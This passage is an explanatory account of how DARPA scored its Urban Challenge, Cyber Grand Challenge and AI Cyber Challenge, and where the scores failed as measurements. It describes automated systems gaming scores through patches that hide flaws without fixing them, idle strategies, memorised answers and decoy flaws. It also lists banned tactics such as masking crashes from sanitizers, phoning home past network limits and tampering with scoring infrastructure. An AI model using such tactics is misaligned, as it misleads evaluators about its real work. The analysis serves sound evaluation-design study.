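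Outsiders could not check the judges' decisions because DARPA did not publish a breakdown of the finishers' penalties. *Carnegie Mellon and GM's Boss Wins DARPA Urban Challenge*, a press report from Victorville, called the process secretive and openly subjective. Some subjectivity was unavoidable, but DARPA could have published a list of incidents with the penalty for each, which would have let other engineers see what it counted as unsafe.

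Even perfect judging would have revealed little about how safe these cars were. A car that committed a serious violation once every 55 miles on average, at random, would have a chance of *e*⁻¹, or about 37 percent, of driving 55 miles without one, so a very unsafe car could easily have had a clean race. Urmson and colleagues pointed out that the streets of Victorville also had no pedestrians, traffic lights or bumper-to-bumper traffic. They thought nobody yet had adequate methods for verifying that such a car would behave as intended before letting it onto public roads.

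## The Cyber Grand Challenge: a purpose-built operating system and its scoring formula

In the Urban Challenge, officials watched the cars and decided which ones had driven badly, but the machines in the Cyber Grand Challenge would submit too many attacks and patches for people to grade. *House Rules* (Price, Zhivich and colleagues, 2018), the organisers' own account of the scoring, says that every measurement had to be automatic, without expert judgment. DARPA therefore designed an operating system, a collection of flawed programs and a scoring formula to fit one another.

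### DECREE

The DECREE operating system, short for DARPA Experimental Cyber Research Evaluation Environment, had seven system calls, which are requests a program makes to the operating system for services such as opening a file or sending data over a network. Linux has more than 300. DECREE's calls let a program stop, send and receive data, wait for data, obtain and release memory, and get random numbers. A DECREE program could not open or save a file, and it had no threads, which ordinary programs use to do several things at once.

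The short list of system calls saved the teams a great deal of work. Almost all of them used symbolic execution, in which a tool treats a program's input as an unknown, like *x* in algebra, and works out which values would make the program reach a particular line. The tool needs a model of what every system call does. *Mechanical Phish* (Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues, 2018), an account by members of the Shellphish team, explains that writing such models for a modern operating system is tedious engineering. An earlier article, *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017), reports that many members thought DECREE did more than anything else to make the contest possible with the technology of the time.

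DECREE also had its own program format. DARPA (2014) described the system as incompatible with any other software in the world, so an attack that a machine invented during the contest would not work on real-world computers.

Legitimate Business Syndicate's *What is DECREE?* explains that a program with the same starting conditions and input would execute the same instructions and access the same memory every time. Random numbers came from a generator with a fixed starting value, or seed. Anyone who knew the seed could have predicted parts of the game, so the organisers mixed contributions from DARPA and all the teams to produce the seed, according to *CGC Monitor*, Forensic Focus' transcript of a talk by two of the organisers.

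DARPA also needed a yes-or-no test of whether an attack had worked. In the qualifying event a crash was enough, but in the final a machine had to demonstrate a capability that an attacker could use, in one of two ways. The first was to crash the program with agreed values in two of the processor's registers (small internal stores), one of which holds the address of the next instruction. An attacker with that much control can usually run their own code. The second was to read four consecutive bytes from a page of 4,096 random bytes that DARPA had placed in the program's memory to stand in for secret data.

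The test was strict, but a machine could pass it by luck. One team's machine guessed four bytes at random when it had no real attack, and it guessed correctly once. Each guess had about a one-in-a-million chance of being right, and a team could make at most about 85,000 guesses in the whole game, so the probability of a team guessing correctly at least once was 8 percent or less.

Teams uploaded attacks and patches for the organisers' computers to run, rather than attacking one another directly. During the final, the organisers also ran the submissions on a simulated copy of the whole system, spread over 32 servers, to look for attempts to tamper with the game, and found none. The machines stood on a stage with no outside network connection, and a robot carried discs of results out to the organisers.

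DECREE was much simpler than the systems real software runs on. Trail of Bits objected in *Your tool works better than mine?* (2016) that "the real world doesn't run on DECREE", and rewrote the contest programs to run on Windows, Mac OS X and Linux. After the final, Shellphish's machine, Mechanical Phish, could analyse Linux programs only if they used very few system calls. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues compared using such a prototype on real software to taking a vehicle from the first desert race into a city. The simplification seems justified for a first contest, since teams would otherwise have spent much of their two years modelling Linux, but it makes a CGC score a poor guide to how a machine would do outside DECREE.

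### The flawed programs

DARPA paid contractors to write the programs, which were held-out tasks, like the desert route in 2005. In its instructions for the final, *Submitting a Challenge Binary*, DARPA asked for network services that did realistic jobs, such as file transfer or remote login, without using any real protocol. Contractors could not share code with each other, and each could reuse only general library functions from one program to the next. These rules presumably stopped machines from recognising familiar code.

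Every program had at least one planted flaw that an attacker could reach over the network, usually a memory error like the missing length check in the customer-name program. DARPA wanted the difficulty to range from challenging to beyond the state of the art, because programs that every machine or no machine could break would not distinguish between the teams.

Contractors had to deliver much more than the program:

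- the source code, in a form that could produce both a flawed and a repaired version
- at least one PoV for each planted flaw
- a generator able to produce at least a million different tests of normal behavior, which DARPA called polls
- a description of each flaw, with a rating of easy, medium or hard for finding it, proving it and fixing it

DARPA then checked that the PoVs worked on the flawed version and failed on the repaired one, and that both versions passed the polls. It needed so many polls because, with only a few fixed tests, a machine could have submitted a program that answered only those tests.

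The planted flaws gave DARPA an answer key. Chris Eagle, one of the organisers, counted 20 programs in which the machines proved a vulnerability during the final, and at least five of those contained flaws that their programmers had not intended, according to his message in Auto (2017), *DARPA CGC Recap*. His count gives some reason to doubt what Trail of Bits wrote shortly before the final, that it had very high confidence that people had found all the bugs in the programs released so far. An answer key for complex programs is therefore likely to be incomplete, even when the people who planted the flaws wrote every line.

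### The 2015 qualifying event

On June 3, 2015, machines from 28 teams received 131 programs and had 24 hours to return patched versions and inputs that crashed the originals. People could restart a failed machine, but they could not use anything they learned from the programs. Human hacking contests typically had about 10 programs and lasted 48 hours, according to DARPA.

The organisers scored each program by multiplying three numbers, called availability, security and evaluation. Availability measured how well the patched program still worked, from 0 to 1. Security was 0 unless the patch stopped at least one of the contractor's proofs of vulnerability (PoVs), and it rose to 2 if the patch stopped all of those and all the other teams' PoVs. Evaluation was 2 if the team had crashed the original program and 1 if it had not. A team could therefore earn at most 4 points per program, or 524 in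 all, and got nothing for returning a program unchanged.

The contractors' PoVs counted for more than those of other teams because the organisers worried about fake entrants. A team could have registered extra teams under other names, had them submit attacks it already knew how to block, and collected the points.

Together, the 28 machines fixed all 590 flaws that DARPA knew about, but individual machines performed less well. Shellphish, which qualified, crashed 42 of the 131 programs and prevented crashes in 49.

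The ranking depended heavily on how fast the patched programs ran. A patch that added up to 10 percent to a program's processor time or memory use carried no penalty, but one that added 100 percent reduced the score for that program to zero. Trail of Bits found flaws in 65 programs, the second-highest number, and patched 94, yet it finished ninth and missed the final. Trail of Bits' *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015) reports that the company's own tests had predicted 106 points and second place, but its official score was 21.36. DARPA measured a typical increase of 76 percent in processor time from the company's patches, while the company's own tests had shown 33 percent even for its slowest method. Relying on those tests, it had reduced memory use at the expense of speed.

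DARPA had kept its measuring tools secret so that nobody could game them. Teams could check their patches against the official measurements at two practice events, but Trail of Bits did not have its patching system fully working until after the second. Penalising slow patches was reasonable, since users often refuse security products that slow their computers. Hiding the measurement was harder to justify, because it made the score depend partly on how well a team guessed what DARPA was measuring. Price and colleagues later concluded that the secrecy had caused too much ambiguity, and they advised other organisers to make their metrics transparent.

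### The formula for the final

The final was a game of 96 rounds in which each machine defended its own copies of the programs and attacked its rivals' copies. In every round, a team received a score for each program in play:

score = 100 × availability × security × evaluation

Availability was the lower of two numbers between 0 and 1, one for functionality and one for performance. Functionality depended on the share of polls that the program passed. Performance depended on the largest of four figures: the increases over the original in processor time, memory and elapsed time, and a quarter of the increase in file size. The organisers ignored increases of up to 5 percent.

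A team's security score was 2 if no rival broke into its copy of the program in that round and 1 if any did. The organisers no longer used the contractors' PoVs, because they expected those PoVs to stop working once the machines had changed the programs.

Evaluation was 1 + *k*/6, where *k* is the number of rivals, out of six, whose copies the team broke into. A team that broke into three rivals' copies scored 1.5 for evaluation.

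The organisers multiplied the terms because a program that does nothing is easy to write and perfectly secure. Its security is 2, but it fails every poll, so its availability and its score are both zero. If the organisers had added the terms, a team could have replaced all its programs with ones that do nothing and still collected the security points.

When a team patched a program by replacing it, the team scored zero for that program for one round, and its rivals could download the new version and look for weaknesses in it. The organisers wanted to imitate the harm of taking a real service offline and to discourage teams from constantly replacing their programs.

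Suppose the customer-name program has ten rounds left. A team has no attack of its own, so its evaluation is 1. It has a patch that stops every attack but slows the program, which lowers its availability to 0.95.

| Choice | Score per round | Ten-round total |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the program alone; nobody breaks in | 100 × 1 × 2 × 1 = 200 | 2,000 |
| Leave the program alone; a rival breaks in every round | 100 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 100 | 1,000 |
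| Patch it | 0 once, then 100 × 0.95 × 2 × 1 = 190 | 1,710 |

The patch gains the team 710 points if a rival would otherwise have broken in and loses it 290 if not. On average, it raises the team's score only if the chance of a break-in is above 29 percent. Even for a flawless patch, with an availability of 1, the chance must be above 20 percent. A team that is attacking successfully loses more while the program is offline, because its evaluation also drops out of the score. With an evaluation of 1.5, it loses 300 points in that round instead of 200.

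A successful attack also lowered the victim's score by more than it raised the attacker's. A team that broke into one rival's copy raised its own score for the round from 200 to 233, while the rival's score fell from 200 to 100.

### The 2016 final

The final took place in Las Vegas on August 4, 2016, and lasted a little over nine hours. Each machine ran on 64 servers supplied by DARPA, and its builders could not intervene. The organisers introduced 82 programs over the day and usually had 15 in play at once. DARPA (2016) confirmed the first two places the next morning but did not verify the third until August 7. The points and break-ins in the table come from Team Shellphish.

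| Place | Machine | Team | Points | Prize | Programs it broke into | Programs on which rivals broke in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mayhem | ForAllSecure | 270,042 | $2 million | 11 | 16 |
| 2 | Xandra | TECHx | 262,036 | $1 million | 4 | 14 |
| 3 | Mechanical Phish | Shellphish | 254,452 | $750,000 | 15 | 12 |
| 4 | Rubeus | Deep Red | 251,759 | None | 6 | 15 |
| 5 | Galactica | CodeJitsu | 247,534 | None | 9 | 16 |
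| 6 | Jima | CSDS | 246,437 | None | 2 | 18 |
| 7 | Crspy | disekt | 236,248 | None | 6 | 17 |

The machines did things that nobody had seen a computer do unaided. Communications of the ACM reported that one of them proved a version of "crackaddr", a flaw in the Sendmail mail program that researchers had long used as an example of a bug too hard to find automatically. But most of the successful attacks were much simpler. Eagle wrote that most of the flaws were stack overflows, much like the one in the customer-name program, and that he knew of only one legitimate success against a more difficult kind of memory error.

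Mayhem then played against human teams at DEF CON, a hacking conference held the same week, and finished last of 15. It scored 72,047 points, close behind the next team's 73,368. Brumley (2018), who headed ForAllSecure, wrote in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* that Mayhem had been ahead of some teams on two of the three days.

Mechanical Phish broke into the most programs and lost control of the fewest, yet it came third. Its builders had expected rivals to exploit about 70 percent of the programs, roughly the share that machines had crashed in the qualifying event, so they had it patch almost everything. The teams broke into only 20 of the 82 programs, or 24 percent. At that rate, in the worked example, a flawless patch applied before any attack would barely be worthwhile, and one with an availability of 0.95 would not be.

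Team Shellphish estimated that it lost about 17,000 points because of the rounds offline. According to the team's simulations, Mechanical Phish would have come second with 267,065 points if it had never patched anything, and first with 271,506 if it had patched each program only after launching its own attack. These figures assume that the other machines would have behaved the same way, so the narrow win is uncertain. The estimated loss from patching is more convincing because it follows directly from the rule about going offline.

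### What the measurements missed

The organisers wanted machines to repair the specific flaw in each program. They hoped that penalties for extra memory and processor time would discourage generic protections, which make attacks harder without removing the flaw. But many of the contest programs were so small that a single extra page of memory could reduce the availability score to zero. To allow for some extra memory use, the organisers padded each program with a PDF document and code that computed its checksum.

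Teams found they could delete the padding. This freed enough memory and processor time to add generic protections with little or no overall increase in resource use, and many replacement programs used less than the originals. In the talk that Forensic Focus transcribed, the organiser Michael Thompson said that the patches were generic and didn't really fix the bugs. A program could therefore earn a security score of 2 with its flaw still in place, because the score meant only that the six rival teams had failed to break in during one round.

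Some machines also interfered with their rivals' scores. One team's attacks ended in an infinite loop, which used up processor time on the victim's computer and could slow its other programs. Price and colleagues didn't measure whether this changed anyone's score. Another team planted an easy flaw that looked real in ordinary analysis tools but was unreachable on the contest hardware, and several rivals wasted attacks on it.

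Availability measurements were noisy even when no team had changed the program. Every team started with the same unpatched copy of each new program, so all of them should have had the same availability in the first rounds. Team Shellphish found that the average for these rounds ranged from 0.9824 for its own machine, Mechanical Phish, to 0.9985 for Jima. That difference of 1.6 percentage points could easily have decided the $750,000 prize for third place, since the gap between third and fourth was only 1.1 percent. Mechanical Phish came third despite having the lowest average.

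A bad patch could also affect unrelated programs. After Mechanical Phish replaced one program in round 39, the measured performance of its other patched programs fell sharply, and it withdrew all those patches. Its score fell from 2,792 points in that round to 1,048 in the next. Team Shellphish called this cross-talk in the scoring. Price and colleagues described similar cases as self-inflicted, because a program that used too much processor time could slow everything else on the same computer. A real server would behave the same way, but the machine received no indication of which patch was responsible.

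### Whether doing nothing paid

Mayhem did nothing for about the last 30 rounds because it was taking too long to receive data from the game, but it still won. This prompted fuzyll (2016), a security specialist who had done some early work on an employer's CGC entry, to ask whether doing nothing was the only way to win. DARPA had released the raw data, so fuzyll could calculate what a machine would have scored if it had never patched a program or attacked anyone.

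For each program in each round, fuzyll gave the idle machine 200 points if no team had a working attack and 100 if any team had broken into a rival's copy. The total was 258,500 points, enough for third place. Team Shellphish did its own calculation, using the harsher assumption that once anyone had broken into a program, the idle machine would remain vulnerable for as long as that program stayed in play. Its total was 255,678 points, also enough for third.

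Mayhem built its lead by playing well and kept it because inactivity lost it few points. Adding up fuzyll's round-by-round scores shows that Mayhem was 9,544 points ahead of Xandra after round 49, when it made its last successful attack. In the remaining 46 rounds, Mayhem scored 125,028 points, almost the same as the idle machine's 125,300. Only Xandra outscored Mayhem in that period, by just 1,538 points. Mechanical Phish made nearly 200 successful attacks over roughly the same rounds and still scored about 2,100 points less than Mayhem.

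Machines lost few points by doing nothing because attacks were rare. By fuzyll's count, at least one team had a working attack in only 18 percent of cases (259 of 1,422), counting each program once for every round it was in play. If all seven machines had done nothing all day, each would have scored 284,400 points, more than the winner's actual score.

The idle machine's exact place is uncertain. Fuzyll pointed out that some attacks may have failed only because the target program was patched. Team Shellphish thought that teams had probably not held many attacks back, because Mayhem had patched only 10 programs. Both calculations also depend on small margins. In Team Shellphish's version, the idle machine beat Mechanical Phish by 0.5 percent, which is less than the noise in the availability scores. The safer conclusion is that an idle machine would have done about as well as the middle of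 the field. It could not have won a prize in practice, because it would have scored zero in the qualifying event and never reached the final.

Not everyone blamed the rules. In fuzyll's view, the design was solid, and the result showed how hard the problem was and how incomplete the machines were. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Cyber Grand Shellphish* described the outcome as a coincidence of the teams' scores and called it unfair to judge DARPA by it. An idle machine would have done badly against stronger attackers, but the formula is a weak measurement for the same reason, because the same machine with the same patches could get a very different score against different opponents. All 82 programs had at least one planted flaw, yet on 62 of them every team received full marks for security throughout, whether or not it had patched anything, because no rival managed to break in.

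The totals are also misleading because they are measured from zero instead of from the score a machine would have earned by doing nothing. Mayhem's total was only 3 percent higher than Xandra's, but Mayhem beat fuzyll's idle machine by 11,542 points and Xandra beat it by 3,536. The other five machines each scored lower than the idle machine. These margins are a better measure of what the machines' decisions were worth, but they are still a poor measure of how good the machines were at finding flaws, since Mechanical Phish was good at finding them and still scored below the idle machine.

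When they designed the rules, Price and colleagues considered a machine that does nothing. In their two-team example, a machine that attacks and patches perfectly scores 4 in a round, before scores are multiplied by 100, and its idle opponent scores 1. But if neither side can attack, an idle machine scores 2, the same as one with a perfect patch. The organisers could have found this problem by simulating a whole game in which attacks succeeded on only a quarter of the programs.

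Running the contractors' PoVs in every round, as in the qualifying event, would have reduced the idle machine's score to 142,200 points, about half of Mayhem's actual total. But an exploit often depends on exactly where code and data are in memory, so a machine might have defeated a fixed PoV by rearranging the program without repairing it. The organisers could have used the contractors' PoVs against unpatched programs and left rivals to test the replacements. This would have removed the reward for inaction, but a patch's security score would still have depended on how good the other six machines were.

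## The AI Cyber Challenge: tasks, software and scoring

DARPA got clean measurements in the CGC by building a small artificial software environment. AIxCC used real software, so the organisers had to plant flaws in programs they hadn't written, decide when two crashes had the same cause, and judge patches to projects with up to 4.9 million lines of code. The scored round of the final opened on June 26, 2025. It had 48 scored tasks containing 63 known flaws, according to Zhang and colleagues, who include both organisers and competitors.

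### One flaw in curl

One of these tasks used curl, a widely installed program and library for transferring data over the internet. Like all the software in the final, it came from OSS-Fuzz, a free Google service that looks for flaws in open-source projects by fuzzing them. Early in the contest, Google reported that the service had helped find and fix more than 11,000 vulnerabilities in over 1,200 projects. Projects in OSS-Fuzz already have harnesses and build instructions, which saved the organisers much of the engineering they had done for each project in the semifinal. They drew up a list of software that matters to infrastructure and health care, then worked with Google to add the projects that OSS-Fuzz lacked. The final used 24 projects, 14 in C and 10 in Java.

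For this task, the organisers took the version of curl from December 9, 2024, about 240,000 lines long, and wrote a change affecting 1,252 lines in 33 files. *AIxCC curl details* (2025), a blog post by curl's maintainer, describes two flaws in the change. The first is in code that reads a header called X-Powered-By, in which a web server names the software it runs on. The code copies the header's text into a space of 64 bytes without checking its length, the same mistake as in the customer-name program. The second flaw is in the code for a network protocol that the organisers made up.

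Merging the change on GitHub, a site where many open-source projects are developed, triggered the task automatically. DARPA's *How the APIs fit together* explains that a single competition API, a fixed way for programs to exchange messages, then sent the task to every team's CRS and collected the answers. Each CRS received the curl source code, the proposed change, tools for building and running the program, and a six-hour deadline. It ran on cloud computers that its builders could no longer access, and it could contact only the competition API, approved language models and the sites it needed to build the software.

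A CRS could earn points with four kinds of submission:

- A PoV, which was a file of input data and the name of the harness to feed it to. The organisers ran it and checked that it crashed the program reliably. For the curl flaw, a server reply with an overlong header would do.
- A patch, which was a list of changes to the C or Java source code. It could not alter the harness or the tests.
- A verdict on a bug report. During some tasks, the organisers sent every CRS a report of a possible flaw in SARIF, a standard format for tools that examine code without running it. The CRS had to say whether the report was correct and give a reason. Five of the 13 reports described flaws that did not exist.
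- A bundle, which was a statement that a particular PoV, patch or report concerned the same flaw as another.

The maintainer thought the flaws planted in curl were straightforward and not well hidden, and suspected that many current tools could find them, but had not looked closely at the tasks for other projects. The organisers deliberately made some flaws easy to trigger. Zhang and colleagues report that they designed most of the flaws in Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, to test patching and the sorting of duplicates rather than discovery.

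### Full and delta scans

The curl task was a delta scan, in which a CRS scored only for flaws that a change had introduced or exposed. An old flaw counted if the change made it reachable, for example by enabling a disabled feature. In a full scan, a flaw anywhere in the project counted if an input to one of the harnesses could trigger it. The final had 32 delta scans of six hours and 16 full scans of 12 hours.

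Delta scans give a CRS much less code to search, since it can start with about a thousand changed lines instead of a whole project. They are also closer to how a maintainer would probably use a CRS, to check each contribution before accepting it. Full scans are more like an audit of software that people already use.

DARPA's website listed a fifth curl task with no vulnerabilities, and the maintainer wondered whether it was a trick question. Zhang and colleagues explain that some tasks had no planted flaw and served only as places to look for zero-days. They count eight such tasks, but their table shows 12.

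Their table also shows a weakness in the design. The delta scans with planted flaws had changes of 163 to 1,407 lines, while those without had changes of 3,232 to more than a million. A CRS could therefore have identified every delta scan with a planted flaw by counting the changed lines, and saved its budget for those tasks. Zhang and colleagues describe no system that did this. Organisers of a similar contest could easily remove the clue by planting some flaws in large, ordinary updates.

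### From the semifinal to the final

DARPA held the semifinal in August 2024 on five projects, which it lists as the Linux kernel, Jenkins, Nginx, SQLite3 and Apache Tika. The rules changed considerably over the following year. The table compares the final with the semifinal format in DARPA's *AIxCC Semifinal Competition (ASC) Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2024). A sanitizer is a tool that engineers build into a program to stop it when it does something unsafe, such as writing past the end of a block of memory.

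| | Semifinal | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Five projects, including the Linux kernel | 24 OSS-Fuzz projects, without the kernel |
| Where flaws counted | In changes the organisers had added to the project's history | In one change, or anywhere in the project |
| Valid PoV | Had to set off a specified sanitizer | Any reliable crash |
| Valid patch | Only for a flaw the same CRS had proved | For any known flaw |
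| Language models | Approved commercial models only | Custom models too, if open and reproducible |
| Reports and bundles | Not scored | Scored |
| Rounds | One scored round | Three rehearsals, then one scored round |

The new patch rule, which let a CRS submit a patch without a PoV in the final, made the biggest difference to what DARPA could measure. In the semifinal, a CRS that was good at repairing code but poor at finding flaws had few chances to show its repair skills. The looser rule for PoVs addressed a complaint by Trail of Bits that three official categories of memory error could all describe the same flaw. Under the old rule, a CRS could have found a real flaw but lost the points by choosing the wrong label.

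Teams also got more time and money for each task. Trail of Bits welcomed this in *Kicking off AIxCC's Finals with Buttercup* (2025) because its system could run more fuzzing and test its patches more thoroughly.

The rehearsal rounds opened on April 1, May 6 and June 5, 2025. They were unscored but otherwise resembled the final, with each CRS running for days while its team had no access to it. *Two-year Recap*, by a member of the finalist team 42-b3yond-6ug, describes what went wrong. In the first round, the team's collection of test inputs grew so large that compressing it stopped some of the fuzzers, and another tool failed on code written in a newer version of C. In the second, the system hit limits on how often it could query language models, and the software that passed messages between its parts sometimes crashed. These were ordinary engineering faults, but they would have badly hurt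 the team's result in the scored round, when nobody could have repaired them.

DARPA issued its revised scoring guide on June 6, the day after the last rehearsal opened and 20 days before the final, too late for the rehearsals to prepare teams for the new rules. The guide included new details on how the organisers would treat duplicate submissions. In response, the team 42-b3yond-6ug wrote two new components to filter out duplicate patches, close to the deadline for submitting its system. Zhang and colleagues report that a bug in the team's patch submission system later lowered its score. They don't say whether the late changes caused the bug, but the timing made such bugs more likely.

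### The memorisation dispute

In January 2024, Trail of Bits questioned in *Our thoughts on AIxCC's competition format* whether the contest would measure reasoning at all. DARPA's first example put a flaw disclosed in 2021 back into the Linux kernel. Commercial language models had almost certainly seen such flaws in training, sometimes with detailed explanations, so a system built on them might recall the answer instead of working it out. Because models do worse on unfamiliar problems, the company expected that a high-scoring system could struggle on other software.

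Trail of Bits recommended that DARPA exclude flaws that had become public before the models' training ended, and that it keep at least 65 percent of the projects secret before each stage. If teams knew the projects in advance, they could tune their tools to those projects and their past flaws.

DARPA revised the semifinal rules that spring after collecting public comments. It promised that fewer than a third of the planted flaws would be based on existing ones. It also replaced each project's recorded history with a new one and said it would not release every project in advance, though teams knew that Linux and Jenkins would appear. For the final, it announced no projects in advance. The organisers wrote most of the flaws by hand, taking ideas from past ones, so that the models could not have seen them in training.

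While the final was under way, Trail of Bits gave a different account in *Buckle up, Buttercup, AIxCC's scored round is underway* (2025), describing the flaws as "often actual historic vulnerabilities" that the organisers had put back. Zhang and colleagues are the better source on this point, because they had the organisers' complete task files, while Trail of Bits wrote before the tasks were public. The curl flaws support their account, since nearly all were in features that curl has never had. Curl's maintainer was told that reusing old flaws had been the general idea, but the organisers did not do so for curl.

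There was probably at least one famous exception. Zhang and colleagues list a task based on a July 2013 version of Log4j, a Java logging library, in which an attacker could make the program interpret text as instructions. The project, the date and the type of flaw all match Log4Shell, one of the most heavily publicised vulnerabilities of 2021. Descriptions of it would have appeared many times in any large language model's training data.

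Writing new flaws by hand prevents a model from recalling the answer, but it can make the flaws conspicuous. One of the invented protocols in curl was called "totallyfineprotocl". According to *Two-year Recap*, some flaws in the rehearsal rounds triggered only on an input containing a string such as "crashycrashy" or "eMezilaireseD", which is "DeserializeMe" backward. A model trained on the real curl code may also detect that a protocol doesn't belong there. Historic flaws are realistic, but a model may have memorised them. Zero-days avoid both problems, but there is no list of known flaws to score the results against.

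Keeping the projects secret also had a limited effect, because the list of OSS-Fuzz projects is public. Five of the seven finalists collected test inputs before the final, many from OSS-Fuzz and related public sources, and matched them to the projects when the tasks arrived. This is reasonable preparation, and a security team could do the same at work. However, it makes the scores better evidence of performance on well-known open-source projects than on private code that neither the teams nor the models have seen.

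### The scoring formula

DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) sets the value of a PoV at 2 points, a correct patch at 6 and a correct verdict on a bug report at 1. Patches were worth the most because they solve a developer's problem, whereas a PoV only demonstrates it. The organisers multiplied each value by a factor that fell steadily from 1 to 0.5 over the task:

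time factor = 0.5 + remaining time / (2 × total time)

The clock for a verdict started when the organisers sent the report. Correctly bundling a PoV with a patch added half the combined points of the two. Including a report in that bundle added 3 points, while linking a report to only a PoV or only a patch earned 1 or 2 points.

The organisers then added up the points for the task and multiplied the sum by an accuracy multiplier:

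accuracy multiplier = 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴

Here *r* is the share of accurate submissions among those counted as either accurate or inaccurate. A team's final score was the sum of its task scores.

Suppose a CRS finds the curl flaw and submits a PoV after three of the six hours. It submits a patch after four and a half hours and then bundles the two.

| Submission | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
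| PoV at half time | 2 × (0.5 + 0.5/2) | 1.5 |
| Patch at three-quarters of the time | 6 × (0.5 + 0.25/2) | 3.75 |
| Correct bundle | 0.5 × (1.5 + 3.75) | 2.625 |
| Total | | 7.875 |

If the CRS made no other submissions, *r* is 1 and it keeps all 7.875 points. If it also submitted three PoVs that failed to crash the program, *r* is 0.5 and the multiplier is 0.9375. The score then falls by only 6 percent, to about 7.38, even though half of the submissions were wrong.

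A wrong bundle lowered the score much more. If the PoV and patch were both valid but concerned different flaws, the organisers would subtract the 2.625 points instead of adding them, leaving the CRS with 2.625 rather than the 5.25 it would have had without a bundle. The wrong bundle would also count as inaccurate, which would lower the score slightly further, to 2.59.

The penalty was smaller when the patch didn't work, because the patch was then worth nothing and the team lost only half the value of the PoV, or 0.75 points in this example. Zhang and colleagues found that 91 of the 99 bundles in the final were correct and that seven of the eight failures were due to bad patches, so in practice the bundle score mostly rewarded good patches a second time. Zhang and colleagues give −7 as the lowest possible bundle score, but under the formula in DARPA's guide it is −4, because the bonus for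 linking a report falls to zero when any link is wrong.

### What counted as accurate

The organisers did not treat every failed or repeated submission as a mistake.

| Effect on accuracy | Submissions |
|---|---|
| Accurate | A working PoV for a new flaw; a patch selected for scoring; a correct final verdict; a correct bundle |
| Inaccurate | A PoV that does not crash the program reliably; a patch that does not apply, build or fix a known flaw; a duplicate patch; a wrong or replaced verdict; a wrong or duplicate bundle |
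| No effect | A duplicate of a working PoV; a patch that builds but fails the project's functional tests |

Duplicate PoVs were harmless because the organisers could use them to test patches, but duplicate patches would waste a maintainer's time. Failing a functional test had no effect because programmers often revise a patch after it fails a test, and a CRS could not always run those tests itself.

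The accuracy multiplier was meant to discourage guessing, but it penalized a CRS's first few mistakes only lightly. Suppose the CRS in the example has made no mistakes and is considering a speculative patch for another flaw, worth 3 points near the deadline. A failure would lower its score by 0.03 points, so the guess is worthwhile if it has more than about a 1 percent chance of being right. After three wrong submissions, the break-even chance rises to about 10 percent. A CRS with no correct submissions in a task could guess freely, because it had no points to lose.

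The formula penalized large numbers of bad submissions more heavily. With one correct submission in ten, a CRS would keep only 34 percent of its points for the task. Five of the seven finalists lost 1.1 points or less to inaccuracy over the whole final. The other two lost 13.5 and 16.3 points. Zhang and colleagues attribute these two teams' low patch accuracy to bursts of invalid submissions on one or two tasks. These penalties seem fair for a research contest, but a maintainer who had to read the submissions would probably want a stricter formula, since at 50 percent accuracy half of them would be a waste of time.

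Speed mattered more than accuracy for most teams. In a delta scan, each hour of delay reduced a patch's value by half a point. An extra hour of testing was therefore worthwhile only if it raised the chance of a correct patch by roughly a tenth, for example from 80 to 88 percent.

### Testing each patch against every team's PoVs

The organisers scored patches after each task closed. They first grouped all the PoVs, from the seven teams and the task's writers, by the flaw they triggered. They did this by comparing crash details and checking which PoVs the organisers' own patches stopped. A team's patch counted as a repair only if it stopped every PoV in the group and the program still built and passed the functional tests.

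In the curl task, a CRS might have found the overflow with a header of 5,000 characters and written a patch that rejects any header over 1,000. Its own PoV would no longer work, so the patch would appear to work. But a rival's PoV with a header of 200 characters would still crash the program, and the patch would earn no points.

DARPA had first planned, in its *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Request for Comments (RFC)* (2023), to use each team's PoVs to test only that team's patches. The new rule also avoided the main weakness of the CGC final, where a program kept full marks for security if no rival attacked it. In AIxCC, the organisers had at least one PoV of their own for every flaw they had planted, but a patch for a zero-day faced a weaker test if only one team had found the flaw.

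Teams had little reason to improve this pool of PoVs. An extra PoV for the same flaw earned no additional points, and because the organisers scored only the last one submitted, sending another reduced the points for that flaw. A small reward for PoVs that defeated other teams' patches would have made the test harder, but it would also have brought back some of the CGC's dependence on the strength of the opposing teams.

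A patch could also pass the functional tests without being a good repair. Google built a trial CRS for DARPA's Linux example and described a crude way to produce patches by undoing parts of the change that introduced the flaw until the crash stops and the tests still pass. This method needs no understanding of the code. In the curl task, deleting the code that handles the X-Powered-By header would stop the overflow, and only a test written for that new feature would detect that it was missing. The organisers could add such tests, and they reserved the right to review patches by hand.

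Zhang and colleagues measured how often automatic checks miss a bad patch. They gave two AI patching tools the flaws from the final, along with PoVs that triggered them. One tool produced 53 patches that built, stopped the PoV and passed the functional tests, but reviewers judged 20 of them wrong. The other tool produced 57 such patches, and reviewers judged 26 wrong. Some patches hid the crash without removing its cause. One, for an image library, stopped the crash but gave edge pixels the wrong colors. The review took two person-weeks, so checking every patch by hand is feasible in a contest of this size but would be hard to do continuously.

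DARPA also chose not to score the speed of patched programs, so a patch that doubled a program's running time could earn full marks. Trail of Bits, which had missed the CGC final largely because its patches were slow, asked for a performance score in its January 2024 comments. DARPA said only that it was considering unscored recognition for patches with little effect on performance. Ignoring speed removed a source of measurement noise but left out something maintainers care about.

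The rule for choosing among a team's patches also rewarded splitting a fix into several patches. The organisers preferred patches that fixed one flaw each, and a patch that fixed several flaws earned the same 6 points as a patch for one. In shadowsocks-libev, a network program, they had planted the same mistake at five places in one function. Five separate patches could earn 30 points, while a single patch correcting all five would earn at most 6, even though many maintainers would probably prefer the single patch.

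### Foreseen ways to cheat

In its 2023 draft, DARPA drew on the CGC organisers' account of their scoring and said that teams should work on finding and repairing flaws, not on analysing or defeating the scoring algorithm. By the final it had drawn up nine grounds for disqualification, most of which describe ways to score well without being good at the task.

| Banned tactic | What a team might gain |
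|---|---|
| Unrealistic patches, which DARPA called "Superman defenses" | Hide a flaw without repairing it, for example by never releasing memory so that the program can't release it twice |
| Malicious patches | Keep the sanitizer from noticing a crash, for example by moving the faulty code into a separate process |
| Phoning home | Get around the network limits and use outside help during the round |
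| Gaming the scoring algorithm | Collect points through a loophole without dealing with any flaws |
| Hacking the infrastructure | Tamper with the systems that run and score the contest |
| Misusing donated credits and resources | Do unrelated work at a sponsor's expense, or use another team's resources |
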